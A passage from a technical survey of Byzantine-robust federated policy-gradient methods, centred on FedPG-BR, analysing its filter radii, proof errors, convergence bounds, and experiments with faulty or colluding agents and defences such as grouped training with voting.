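of the mean. A filter with this radius keeps every honest agent, and accepted vectors lie within $(3+4\alpha)\sigma$ of the true gradient. For three attackers among ten, the filter radius is $2.6\sigma$ and the limit on accepted vectors is $4.2\sigma$, compared with $4\sigma$ and $7\sigma$ when the server doubles the radius. The server already computes the mean, so the change costs nothing. It does require a value of $\alpha$ that is not too low. An operator who has no good estimate can use $3\sigma$, which is enough for any $\alpha$ below one half.

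The table compares the three filters on the nine-agent example in which one Byzantine agent sends $(3.4,\,0)$.

| Filter | Honest agents rejected | Byzantine agents accepted | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 2σ of the nearest candidate (FedPG-BR) | 1 | 4 | 0.99σ |
| within 4σ of the nearest candidate | 0 | 4 | 0.77σ |
| within 2.89σ of the candidates' mean | 0 | 3 | 0.44σ |

The comparison slightly favors the two wider filters, because the attacker chose $(3.4,\,0)$ based on FedPG-BR's radius. If the attacker moves that vector as far out as each filter allows, the errors become about $1.0\sigma$, $1.0\sigma$ and $0.76\sigma$. Using the mean still gives the smallest error in this example, but only experiments could show whether it trains better policies.

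### A similar slip in the running sums

An earlier proof by Alistarh and colleagues also uses one threshold where it needs two. They filter single gradients correctly, but their test on running sums uses the same threshold to select a vector median and to reject machines.

Let $u=\sigma\sqrt{t\ln(16Kn/\delta)}$, where $t$ is the current round and $n$ the planned number of rounds. The first version of their paper, from March 2018, shows that with high probability every honest sum lies within $2u$ of the sum of the true gradients. Any two honest sums are then within $4u$ of each other, and a vector median chosen with that selection radius is within $6u$ of the true sum. The distance from an honest sum to the vector median can therefore be as much as

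$$2u+6u=8u .$$

Claim 3.2c in that version gives $4u$. The slip probably comes from the other total that the server keeps for each machine, which is a single number. When most numbers in a list are honest, their ordinary median lies between two honest values. The median is therefore within $2u$ of the true total, in the corresponding units, and an honest total is within $4u$ of the median. A vector median does not have to lie among the honest vectors, so the $4u$ bound does not carry over.

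The consequences could be more serious than in FedPG-BR, because this algorithm removes a machine permanently. As with Rule 1, though, an honest machine is at risk only if the sums are arranged unfavourably, and the slip does not show that this happens often. Doubling the filter threshold restores the proof. A Byzantine machine that has not been removed could then have a sum up to $14u$ from the true one instead of $10u$, which changes a constant in the convergence bound but not the rate. (The paper's treatment of single gradients needs a similar adjustment. One lemma counts accepted false gradients as at most $4\sigma$ from the true gradient, although the limit is $7\sigma$, and correcting this raises a constant from 32 to 98.)

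The version that Alistarh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS later in 2018 has the same single threshold in its pseudocode and refers to the full paper for the proof. In 2020, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, including the whole 2018 team, published an algorithm whose filtering threshold is twice its selection threshold. In their units, honest sums lie within 4 of the true sum, and so within 8 of one another. The vector median lies within 12 of the true sum, so honest sums lie within 16 of the vector median. Their proof then shows that, with high probability, the server never removes an honest worker.

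Allen-Zhu and colleagues made the 2018 algorithm diverge with an attack that could also make it label most honest workers as Byzantine. They attribute this to the algorithm being designed for convex problems. The threshold may also have contributed, since a filter set at half the safe distance removes honest workers for smaller deviations.

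## What filtering costs in trajectories and convergence

After filtering, the server in FedPG-BR uses the averaged gradient for several small updates before it contacts the agents again. Any error that got past the filter affects all of these updates. The agents can shrink that error only by sampling more trajectories, so it is natural to count trajectories when measuring the extra sampling needed to tolerate Byzantine agents.

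### Several updates from one average

Every agent samples $B$ trajectories for the average $\mu$, which is a lot of sampling for one small update. But $\mu$ estimates the gradient at the broadcast policy $\theta_0$, so it goes out of date as soon as the policy changes. FedPG-BR corrects for this with SCSG (stochastically controlled stochastic gradient), an optimisation method by Lihua Lei and Michael Jordan.

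The server draws a random number $N$ of updates. For each one it samples $b$ new trajectories with its current policy $\theta_i$ and computes

$$v_i=\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[g(\tau_j\mid\theta_i)-\omega(\tau_j)\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\Big]+\mu,\qquad \theta_{i+1}=\theta_i+\eta\,v_i .$$

The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the start of the round. Both of its terms use the same trajectory, so most of the noise cancels. At the first update the two policies are identical, so the bracket is zero and the server follows $\mu$.

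The factor $\omega$ is the importance weight. The new trajectories come from $\theta_i$, but the second term needs the average over trajectories of $\theta_0$. The server therefore multiplies by the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\omega(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau\mid\theta_0)}{p(\tau\mid\theta_i)}=\prod_{h=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi_{\theta_0}(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(a_h\mid s_h)} .$$

The environment's own probabilities cancel, so the server can compute the weight without knowing them.

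In the left-or-right example, suppose the broadcast policy goes left half the time and the current policy goes left 60% of the time. The true gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.24. The bracket is −0.18 for an episode that goes left and 0.25 for one that goes right. These average to exactly −0.01, the change in the true gradient, with a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 5.1 for a fresh gradient estimate from the same episode. Without the importance weight, the average correction would be −1.06, and the server would move in the wrong direction even if $\mu$ were perfect.

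The number of updates per round follows a geometric distribution with mean $B/b$. In the CartPole experiments, $B$ is around 16 and $b=4$, so a round has about four updates on average, and about one round in five has none. The number is random so that the proof can turn a bound on a single update into a bound on a round. This works because, with $b=1$, the expected gain from one further update is exactly $1/B$ of the expected gain over the whole round.

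### Smooth policies and stable weights

Besides the noise bound $\sigma$, the convergence theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. In addition to the limit $G$ on the length of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, this requires its derivative to have size at most $M$. The expected return is then $L$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move, with

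$$L=\frac{HR\,(M+HG^2)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Constants like this one limit the step size. For CartPole with $G=M=1$, the theorem holds only for step sizes of at most about $2.5\times10^{-10}$. Fan and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step and that the theorem does not cover.

The other assumption is that the variance of the importance weights never exceeds some constant $W$. This is hard to guarantee because each weight is a product over every action in an episode. Suppose an episode has 500 independent left-or-right choices. If the probability of going left moves from 50% to 51%, the weight has a variance of about 0.22. If it moves to 60%, the variance is about 730 million. No finite $W$ covers all pairs of policies, since the variance grows without limit as the current policy's probability of choosing one of the actions approaches zero.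 The assumption is more plausible if it only has to cover the policies that occur within one round, especially when the steps are small. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, object that nobody can verify it in practice.

### How the filter's error enters the bound

Let $e=\mu-\nabla J(\theta_0)$ be the error of the filtered average. The bracket is correct on average, so

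$$\mathbb{E}[v_i]=\nabla J(\theta_i)+e .$$

Every update in the round contains the same error $e$. The server's new trajectories correct for changes in the policy, but not for a false vector that passed the filter.

The proof starts from smoothness, which gives a lower limit on the gain from one update. The geometric distribution then turns this into a statement about round $t$, which takes the policy from $\tilde\theta_{t-1}$ to $\tilde\theta_t$:

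$$\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\tilde\theta_t)\|^2\le\frac1B\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\tilde\theta_t)-J(\tilde\theta_{t-1})\big]+2\eta\,\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2 .$$

If the gradient is still large at the end of a round, then either the policy improved during the round or the filtered average was wrong. Improvement cannot continue forever because the return has a maximum $J^*$. Summing over $n$ rounds and inserting a bound on $\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2$ gives the main result of Fan and colleagues, their Theorem 6:

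$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_{\text{out}})\|^2\le\frac{8\Psi\,[J^*-J(\theta_{\text{start}})]}{nB^{1/3}}+\frac{32\,\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2KB}+\frac{384\,\alpha^2\sigma^2V}{(1-\alpha)^2B}.$$

Here $\Psi$ combines the smoothness constants with $W$, and $V=2\ln(2K/\delta)$ as in the narrow radius. The published theorem has 2, 8 and 96 in place of 8, 32 and 384, and the later correction multiplies the whole right-hand side by four. The proof also omits a square on one smoothness constant, which changes $\Psi$ but not the rate. The output $\theta_{\text{out}}$ is the policy from a randomly chosen round, so the guarantee applies to a typical round rather than the last one.

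The first term is the optimisation error, which shrinks as training continues. The second is sampling noise from the honest agents, which falls as $KB$, the total number of trajectories sampled per round, grows. The third is the damage from Byzantine agents whose vectors pass the filter. For a given Byzantine fraction, only a larger batch per agent reduces this term.

### Trajectories per agent

To bring the squared gradient down to $\varepsilon$, each term must be of order $\varepsilon$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, sampling noise requires $B\approx1/(\varepsilon K)$ and the Byzantine term requires $B\approx\alpha^2/\varepsilon$. The number of rounds is about $1/(\varepsilon B^{1/3})$, so each agent samples $nB\approx B^{2/3}/\varepsilon$ trajectories in total. Substituting the two batch sizes gives Corollary 7:

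$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{5/3}K^{2/3}}+\frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\varepsilon^{5/3}}\right).$$

A single honest agent needs about $1/\varepsilon^{5/3}$ trajectories, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for plain policy gradient. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is a tenfold saving from variance reduction alone. (*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) lists the plain rate as $\varepsilon^{-4}$, which is the same rate when $\varepsilon$ limits the gradient's length instead of its square.)

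Ten agents with no attackers each need $10^{2/3}\approx4.6$ times fewer trajectories than a single agent. With three attackers among the ten, the reduction drops to 2.4-fold. If the Byzantine fraction stays at 0.3, the reduction can never exceed about fivefold, however many agents join, because the second term does not depend on $K$. The two terms are equal at $K=1/\alpha^2$, which is about 11 agents for $\alpha=0.3$ and 100 for $\alpha=0.1$. Adding agents beyond that point reduces the number of trajectories each one needs only a little further.

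Even without attackers, using $K$ agents reduces the number of trajectories each must sample by less than a factor of $K$. Ten agents together sample about twice as many trajectories as one agent would need. Plain distributed gradient methods divide the sampling evenly, at $1/(\varepsilon^2K)$ per agent, but their single-agent rate is worse. Khanduri and colleagues note that the variance-reduced method does better as long as $K$ is at most $1/\varepsilon$.

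The constants are much less favourable. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, and batches of 1,000, the theorem's conditions make $V$ about 28. The two error terms add up to about $1{,}950\,\sigma^2/B$, whereas the corresponding bound for one honest agent training alone is $32\,\sigma^2/B$. To get the same guarantee, each federated agent would need batches 61 times as large and about 16 times as many trajectories overall. By this bound, joining a federation improves the guarantee only if fewer than about one agent in twenty is Byzantine. The bound is loose, so real training may do far better, but the theorem does not show that a federation with 30% Byzantine agents beats training alone.

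### The bound after the survival flaw

Fan and colleagues took their bound on $\mathbb{E}\|e_t\|^2$ from a lemma by Khanduri and colleagues and put in smaller distances. Let $r$ be the assumed distance from the reference vector to the true gradient and $q$ the filter radius, both in units of $\sigma\sqrt{V/B}$. The constant in the Byzantine term is then

$$64\,(q^2+2r^2).$$

Fan and colleagues used $r=1$ and $q=2$, which gives a constant of 384. But the nine-agent counterexample showed that the claim $r=1$ is false, so this constant has no valid proof.

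Doubling the filter radii restores the original argument, with $r=3$ and $q=4$. The lemma then needs $\delta$ to be at most $1/(25KB)$ instead of $1/(5KB)$. It uses only the noise bound and the geometry of the vectors, so it applies to policy gradients as well as to supervised learning. The constant becomes 2,176, and the rate in Corollary 7 stays the same. When the Byzantine term dominates, the larger constant means batches about 5.7 times as large and 3.2 times as many trajectories. Measuring distances from the candidates' mean gives a smaller constant. With $\alpha=0.3$, that filter has $r=1.6$ and $q=2.6$, and the same formula gives about 760.

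The published filter may still achieve the rate without repair, but proving it would take more work. Suppose all honest vectors lie within $T/2$ of the true gradient and Rule 1 accepts at least $(1-\alpha)K$ agents. Then the server rejects at most $\alpha K$ honest agents, and every accepted vector lies within $5T/2$ of the true gradient. The squared error from rejecting honest agents and accepting Byzantine vectors is still of order $\alpha^2\sigma^2V/B$.

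Rule 2 is the obstacle because its radius is fixed at $2\sigma$, and the proof works only if the server rarely uses that rule. With a doubled filter radius, Rule 1 always passes the count check when the honest vectors lie within $T/2$, but with equal radii it may fail. For some arrangements of seven honest vectors, three attackers can keep the count at six and force the server to use Rule 2. Such arrangements are unlikely when batches are large, but a proof would have to bound their probability.

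### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Fan and colleagues call the Byzantine term in Corollary 7 unavoidable, but they give no lower bound for it. The closest result in the work they build on is by Alistarh and colleagues, for convex problems. They proved that, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value with probability at least two-thirds, an algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{D^2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2K}+\frac{\alpha^2D^2\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

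samples from every machine. $D$ limits how far the solution can lie from the starting point. Their own algorithm matches this bound up to logarithms and a smaller term.

The proof uses two straight lines, $f(x)=\varepsilon x/D$ and $f(x)=-\varepsilon x/D$, on the interval from $-D$ to $D$. Their minima are at opposite ends, so an algorithm must work out which way the line slopes. Each honest machine sends noisy measurements of the slope, and their average over $S$ samples is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt S$. A fraction $\alpha$ of Byzantine machines can make the pooled data look the same for both lines if the slopes differ by no more than about $\alpha$ times that error. The server can therefore tell the lines apart only if $\varepsilon/D$ is at least of order $\alpha\sigma/\sqrt S$. Solving for $S$ gives the $\alpha^2/\varepsilon^2$ term.

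This does not settle the case of policy gradients. FedPG-BR looks for a point where the gradient is small, but a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so by that measure every $x$ is equally good. Also, $\varepsilon$ bounds the gap in function value in Alistarh and colleagues' result, but the squared gradient norm in Corollary 7. FedPG-BR's $\varepsilon^{-5/3}$ is therefore not an improvement on their $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

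A later lower bound does concern gradients in non-convex problems. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, bound the number of gradient samples that each agent needs. With $\varepsilon$ as the squared gradient, and leaving out smoothness and the starting gap, it is at least of order

$$\frac{\rho\,\alpha\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)K\varepsilon^2}+\frac1\varepsilon ,$$

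where $\rho$ measures how far the aggregation rule can stray when honest vectors are spread out. They also built a method that matches the bound up to logarithms. For a fixed $\rho$, the Byzantine part grows in proportion to $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha^2$. Their noise assumption is weaker, since it limits only the variance.

FedPG-BR's better dependence on $\varepsilon$ does not contradict this result either. Shi and colleagues assume only that each agent's average gradient changes smoothly. Fan and colleagues assume that the estimate from each trajectory also changes smoothly, which SCSG requires for the noise in the bracket to cancel. Neither lower bound matches FedPG-BR's assumptions, so they do not rule out an algorithm that improves on $\alpha^{4/3}/\varepsilon^{5/3}$.

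### A small gradient can mean a poor policy

In the left-or-right example, a policy that goes left with probability $p$ has a true gradient of $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.01$ the squared gradient is about 0.000098, so the policy is an ε-stationary point for $\varepsilon=0.0001$, although it almost always chooses the worse action and earns 10.01 when it could earn 11. A server could stop at this policy and still satisfy Theorem 6.

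Ganesh and colleagues prove a guarantee about the return itself. In their algorithm, Res-NHARPG, each agent keeps a running gradient estimate $d_t$ and updates it in every round:

$$d_t=\Big(1-\frac1t\Big)\big(d_{t-1}+c_t\big)+\frac1t\,g(\tau_t\mid\theta_t).$$

The correction $c_t$ estimates how much the gradient has changed since the last round. Each agent samples a trajectory with a policy chosen at random between the last two, and computes the correction from second derivatives on that trajectory. The correction replaces the importance weights, and the server needs no trajectories of its own. The server combines the agents' estimates with a robust aggregator and takes a step in the resulting direction.

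An honest agent samples only two trajectories per round, but its error in $d_t$ is an average over all rounds so far, so it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$. As with the running sums of Alistarh and colleagues, attackers can deviate less and less without being detected as training goes on.

After $n$ rounds, the expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{Kn}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log K+\log n}{n}}\right).$$

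The distance between the aggregator's output and the honest mean is at most $\lambda$ times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. The guarantee applies to the final policy, unlike the one in Theorem 6.

It rests on four assumptions:

- The policy class is rich enough. A weighted sum of the entries of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ must predict how much better each action is than the policy's average, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ on the states and actions of an optimal policy.
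- Every direction in parameter space has a noticeable effect on the policy. Formally, no eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta^\top$, ever falls below some $\mu_F>0$.
- The gradient estimates have bounded variance.
- $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is bounded and changes smoothly, much as Fan and colleagues assume.

The first two conditions make the guarantee global because they ensure that a policy with a small gradient also has a nearly optimal return, apart from $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$. The left-or-right policy satisfies the first condition with $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}=0$ but fails the second, because its Fisher information, $p(1-p)$, approaches zero as the probability of either action approaches one. The second condition therefore rules out the kind of policy that gets stuck at $p=0.01$, but it also rules out the best policy,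 which always goes left. Ganesh and colleagues give Gaussian policies with clipped linear means as an example that satisfies the conditions on the policy.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, apart from the bias term, each agent needs about

$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac1K+\lambda^2\Big)$$

trajectories, up to logarithms. For the best aggregators $\lambda$ is of order $\alpha$. The table compares the savings over a single honest agent that the two rates imply when we ignore constants and logarithms.

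| Agents | Byzantine fraction | FedPG-BR | Res-NHARPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 10 |
| no limit | 0.1 | 21.5 | 100 |
| no limit | 0.3 | 5.0 | 11 |

Each column compares a method with its own single-agent version, so the table does not show which method needs fewer trajectories. Comparing them requires a common target, such as a shortfall in return of about $\varepsilon$. Under the assumptions of Ganesh and colleagues, the shortfall is at most proportional to the gradient norm, so FedPG-BR would have to reduce the squared norm to about $\varepsilon^2$. The number of trajectories it needs would then grow as $\varepsilon^{-10/3}$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for their method. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 4.6 million trajectories against 10,000, before constants.

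Constants reduce the savings here too. The smallest $\lambda$ that Ganesh and colleagues list for a large policy network is $2\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or 0.86 at $\alpha=0.3$, which cuts the saving for ten agents from 5.3-fold to 1.2-fold. The aggregator with this $\lambda$ is also NP-hard to compute.

Ganesh and colleagues describe their rate as optimal, but this is partly a conjecture. When the number of attackers is below about $\sqrt K$, the rate matches the known lower bound for a single learner, divided among $K$ agents. For more attackers, they rely on the straight-line example of Alistarh and colleagues. They acknowledge that this example may fall outside the class of problems they study, but believe the bound still holds. For methods that learn action values instead of following a gradient, *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) also reports near-optimal gains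 from collaboration despite adversarial agents.

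## Tests with faulty and hostile agents

The case for FedPG-BR depends on experiments, because the convergence theorem does not show that a federation with 30% Byzantine agents learns faster than an agent on its own. In the first experiments, from 2021, the filter withstood every fault and attack its designers tried, but in 2025 another group published an attack that defeated it.

### The 2021 experiments

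Fan and colleagues trained policies for CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah with ten agents, three of them Byzantine. In each round they ran the server's current policy for ten test episodes and recorded the mean return. They repeated every experiment ten times, with the same random seeds and starting policies for all algorithms, and plotted the averages with 90% bootstrap confidence intervals.

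Without Byzantine agents, FedPG-BR with a single agent did about as well as SVRPG, an earlier variance-reduced method, and both beat plain GPOMDP. FedPG-BR did much better with three agents than with one, and better still with ten.

Fan and colleagues then introduced three kinds of fault. For comparison, they built federated versions of GPOMDP and SVRPG in which the server averages every vector it receives.

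| What the three Byzantine agents did | Plain averaging on HalfCheetah | Plain averaging on CartPole and LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| sent random vectors | worse than one agent alone | worse than one agent alone |
| took random actions | no learning | no learning |
| sent reversed, lengthened gradients | worse than one agent alone | no learning |

In all these cases, FedPG-BR learned about as fast as it did with ten honest agents. A perfect filter would give nearly the same result, because it would leave seven honest agents. By the rate in Corollary 7, each agent in a group of seven needs only about 27% more trajectories than in a group of ten.

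SVRPG serves as a control because it differs from FedPG-BR mainly in the filter. Both used batches of about the same size and made three or four small updates per round on average. They also performed similarly with one agent. When federated SVRPG fails and FedPG-BR does not, the filter is therefore the likely reason.

Plain averaging fails under reversed gradients because, with these numbers, the average is a short vector that points slightly the wrong way. Adam rescales each step, so even a short vector can produce a step of ordinary size.

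### Colluding agents in the 2021 tests

Fan and colleagues also tested two groups of attackers who worked together. The first group knew the filter and tried to do as much damage as possible without being rejected. On all three tasks, FedPG-BR did only slightly worse than with ten honest agents, and much better than a single agent.

This is encouraging, but the attackers had to guess the filter's limits from their own three gradients, so they may have stayed further within those limits than they needed to. The test shows that one informed attack did little damage, but a different one might do more.

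The second group used the Variance Attack, a published method that hides false vectors within the ordinary spread of honest ones. FedPG-BR's performance barely changed. Fan and colleagues attribute this to variance reduction, but that explanation is doubtful because variance reduction happens in the server's own updates, after the filter has run, and does not narrow the spread of the agents' vectors.

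A simpler explanation is that the attack was mild. Its strength setting of 0.18 shifted the false vectors by 0.18 standard deviations. Three such agents among ten move the average by about 0.05 standard deviations, while sampling noise in an average of ten is about 0.32 standard deviations. A similar attack defeated every memoryless rule in the image-classification tests by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, so the result on these three tasks may not carry over to others.

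Both tests used a single agent and ten honest agents as baselines. Neither included an unfiltered average under the same attacks, which would have shown how much of the protection came from the filter.

### Limits of the 2021 design

The experiments were small. The CartPole policy had two hidden layers of 16 units and roughly 390 weights, and the other two policies had between 5,000 and 6,000. A run took 2.5 to 12 hours on a 14-core machine without a graphics card.

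The server also had favourable settings. Its value of $\alpha$ matched the true Byzantine fraction, which never varied. Each task used only one value of $\sigma$, so the results do not show how much a poor estimate would harm performance. The value of $\delta$ was outside the theorem's conditions, so the experiments test the algorithm but not the theorem's guarantee.

The largest omission is a comparison with other robust rules, such as the coordinate-wise median or Krum, which might have passed the same tests. GPOMDP and SVRPG have no protection, so outperforming them shows that filtering is better than not filtering but gives no reason to prefer this filter.

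Some of the faults may also have been too easy to withstand. Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, tested random actions again, with three faulty agents among thirteen. The fault hardly affected even plain averaging on CartPole, though it stopped plain averaging from learning on LunarLander. They concluded that a stronger adversary is needed to demonstrate an advantage over unprotected methods.

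Their CartPole result conflicts with the one from 2021, in which the same fault prevented learning. The smaller share of faulty agents (23% instead of 30%) and the different learning algorithm may each explain some of the difference. The newer result is plausible for CartPole because random pushes topple the pole within a few dozen steps. A faulty agent therefore collects few rewards, and its gradient estimate is probably small compared with those of agents that balance the pole for hundreds of steps.

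### An attack that the filter did not stop

Fang and colleagues supplied the missing comparison. They used 30 agents, nine of them malicious, on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Inverted Pendulum, a balancing task with continuous actions. They compared six aggregation rules:

- plain averaging
- the coordinate-wise median
- the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values of each coordinate before averaging
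- the geometric median
- FLAME, which groups vectors by direction, discards suspicious ones, limits the length of the rest and adds noise
- FedPG-BR

FedPG-BR withstood random vectors, random actions and two attacks from the supervised learning literature. This independently confirms part of the 2021 results, although the random vectors were a very weak test because they were so large. Fang and colleagues drew every coordinate with a variance of 1,000. For a policy with 390 weights, this gives a vector with a length of about 620, or ten thousand times the $\sigma$ used for Cart Pole.

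Their own attack was the only one of the five in the study that did substantial damage to FedPG-BR, and it did so on all three tasks. It is designed to change the direction of the combined vector, while the two supervised-learning attacks are designed to move the vector far from where it would have been. The highest possible reward is 500 on Cart Pole and 1,000 on Inverted Pendulum.

| Rule | Task | Malicious agents | Test reward |
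|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR | Cart Pole | none | 500 |
| FedPG-BR | Cart Pole | new attack, all agents' vectors known | 101.4 |
| FedPG-BR | Cart Pole | new attack, only their own vectors known | 242.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Lunar Lander | none | 219.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Lunar Lander | new attack | −33.3 |
| Trimmed mean | Inverted Pendulum | random actions | 152.7 |

The geometric median and FLAME also failed on Cart Pole, each against at least one of the attacks. Breaking FedPG-BR took a new attack, so it is more robust than the classical rules, but not fundamentally so. The attack still worked when it started halfway through training. When Fang and colleagues added small random differences to the agents' rewards, FedPG-BR's reward under attack fell below 100.

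Fang and colleagues used the same $\sigma$, $\delta$, network size and typical batch size as the 2021 experiments, so unfamiliar settings do not explain the Cart Pole result. The main difference is that they had 30 agents instead of ten, which widens the narrow radius slightly, from $1.32\sigma$ to $1.52\sigma$.

FedPG-BR checks only each vector's distance from the reference vector, although Fang and colleagues describe it as checking both direction and length. A limit on distance constrains direction only if the true gradient is long compared with that limit. With these settings the narrow radius is about 0.09, so when the true gradient is much shorter than that, a vector can point the opposite way and still pass.

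The result does not contradict Theorem 6 either, because the theorem does not cover these settings. Even if it did, its guarantee would be very weak here. With 16 trajectories per agent, the published term for accepted false vectors alone would allow the true gradient to have a length of 0.19, about three times $\sigma$. The later correction to the theorem doubles that length.

### Training several policies and combining their actions

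In the defence by Fang and colleagues, which trains a separate policy in each group, an attacker can directly influence only its own group's policy. The system works in four steps:

1. The server divides the agents into $Q$ separate groups, using a hash of each agent's ID. An agent stays in its group throughout training.
2. Each group trains its own policy from start to finish. Within the group, the server combines gradients with a robust rule such as the coordinate-wise median or FedPG-BR.
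3. When the system is in use, all $Q$ policies receive the current state, and each proposes an action.
4. If the possible actions are discrete, the system takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, it takes the geometric median of the proposals.

With five groups, this restored FedPG-BR's reward on Cart Pole from 101.4 to 500 under the same attack. On Inverted Pendulum, with some agents acting randomly, the trimmed mean's reward rose from 152.7 to 1,000. Three and seven groups also worked on Cart Pole, as did larger federations of up to 90 agents.

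The guarantee for discrete actions comes from counting votes. Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the winning action when everyone is honest, and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. One malicious agent can corrupt at most one policy, which at worst moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. The chosen action therefore stays the same as long as the number of malicious agents $f$ satisfies

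$$f\le\frac{v_1-v_2-t}{2},$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With five groups, a unanimous vote is safe against two malicious agents, a vote of four to one is safe against one, and a vote of three to two is not safe against any. The protection is thus weakest in the states where honest policies disagree.

For continuous actions the combined action can change, but only by a limited amount. If $f<Q/2$, it moves by at most

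$$\frac{2w(Q-f)}{Q-2f},$$

where $w$ is the largest distance between any one policy's proposal and the combined action before the attack. The factor is the same as in the geometric median's bound for gradients. For five groups it is about 2.7 with one malicious agent and 6 with two.

Both guarantees compare the attacked system with the same system before the attack, so they do not establish that the original policies were good. They also apply to only one state at a time. If the vote changes in a single state, the system may then reach states it otherwise never would have.

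### Why the defence worked beyond its guarantee

The guarantee covers at most two malicious agents in five groups, but the tests had nine. If nine malicious agents are spread at random over five groups of six, an average of 4.5 groups contain at least one. The proof treats every such group as corrupted, so it cannot explain the good results.

The robust rule inside each group provides much of the missing protection. To control the vote by numbers alone, the attackers would have to make up at least half of three groups. With nine attackers, this happens in only about 0.6% of random divisions. The experiments support this explanation, because the defence failed when the groups used plain averaging.

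The proportion of honest agents does not fully explain the results, though, since FedPG-BR failed in a single federation where 70% of the agents were honest. Grouping probably also helps because an uneven spread of attackers leaves some groups with a smaller share of them than the federation as a whole, and because voting can correct mistakes that the policies do not share.

Fang and colleagues also report good results on Cart Pole with 12 malicious agents. With that many attackers, about a third of random divisions would make them at least half the members in each of three or more groups, so the outcome may depend partly on how the hash divided the agents.

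How the system combines continuous actions matters too. When Fang and colleagues replaced the geometric median with a plain average or a trimmed mean, attacks on Inverted Pendulum succeeded again. They say the trimmed mean failed because it treats each coordinate separately, but an action in this task has only one coordinate. It more likely failed because there were more bad proposals than it trims.

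### What grouping costs

Each policy learns from only its own group's data. With 30 agents in five groups, the server averages six gradient estimates instead of 30, so the variance of an honest average is five times as large. If all agents are honest, the rate in Corollary 7 implies that each needs about 2.9 times as many trajectories to reach the same accuracy. If 30% of the agents in every group are Byzantine, the factor is about 1.7, because part of the required number of trajectories does not depend on the number of agents. These figures leave out constants, and a vote may perform better than the individual policies.

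Agents do no more work per round than before, but if the groups use FedPG-BR, the server must sample its own trajectories for five policies instead of one. The finished system must also store five networks and run all of them for every action. This takes little memory and compute for a network with 390 weights, but a lot for a large one.

Extending the guarantee to more attackers soon leaves too few agents per group. Even when every vote is unanimous, the server would need 19 groups to cover nine attackers. Thirty agents would then average fewer than two per group, too few for a majority to outvote an attacker, and would share almost no data.

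In October 2026, *When to Intervene?* reported that intermittent manipulation could still degrade policies under both FedPG-BR and grouped training. This implies that an agent's contributions can pass a filter in every round and still be harmful.

### Other tests and larger models

*Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* tested the same two-stage filter in a simulation of five companies that compete to serve customers with drones. Two of the five sent very noisy gradients. With a fixed noise bound, the filter was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax. In some rounds it accepted three companies, the correct number, and in others all five.

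The version with a changing bound consistently accepted three companies, and its reward stabilized. The unfiltered average diverged, and a company training alone failed to learn. This supports the earlier concern that one value of $\sigma$ may not suit a whole training run. But the filter may have accepted the right number of companies without accepting the right ones, and random noise is the easiest fault to detect.

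The changing bound also has a weakness that this test could not reveal. The server calculates the bound from the distances between all pairs of vectors, including the false ones, so Byzantine companies help set the limit meant to exclude them. With two Byzantine companies among five, seven of the ten pairs involve at least one of them.

All of these tests used small policy networks. The filter does not transfer easily to training language models, which is the most prominent use of reinforcement learning on large models. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies decentralised training with GRPO, a method that improves a language model by comparing the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. The participating computers usually share the answers, and each then calculates its own update. No server combines gradients, so there is no point at which to filter them, and any check has to examine the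 answers instead.

Some systems of this kind exchange gradients, and a filter could in principle work there. For a model with 7 billion weights, ten gradients take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number. FedPG-BR's importance weights would be a harder problem, because they vary more when an episode has more actions, and each token of a language model's answer counts as an action.

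## Aggregation without a filter, a server or identical environments

FedPG-BR needs a noise bound, a server that every agent trusts, and identical environments. Later methods don't need the noise bound or the trusted server. The assumption of identical environments is harder to remove, because an honest agent in an unusual environment can send the same vectors as an attacker.

### Resilient averaging

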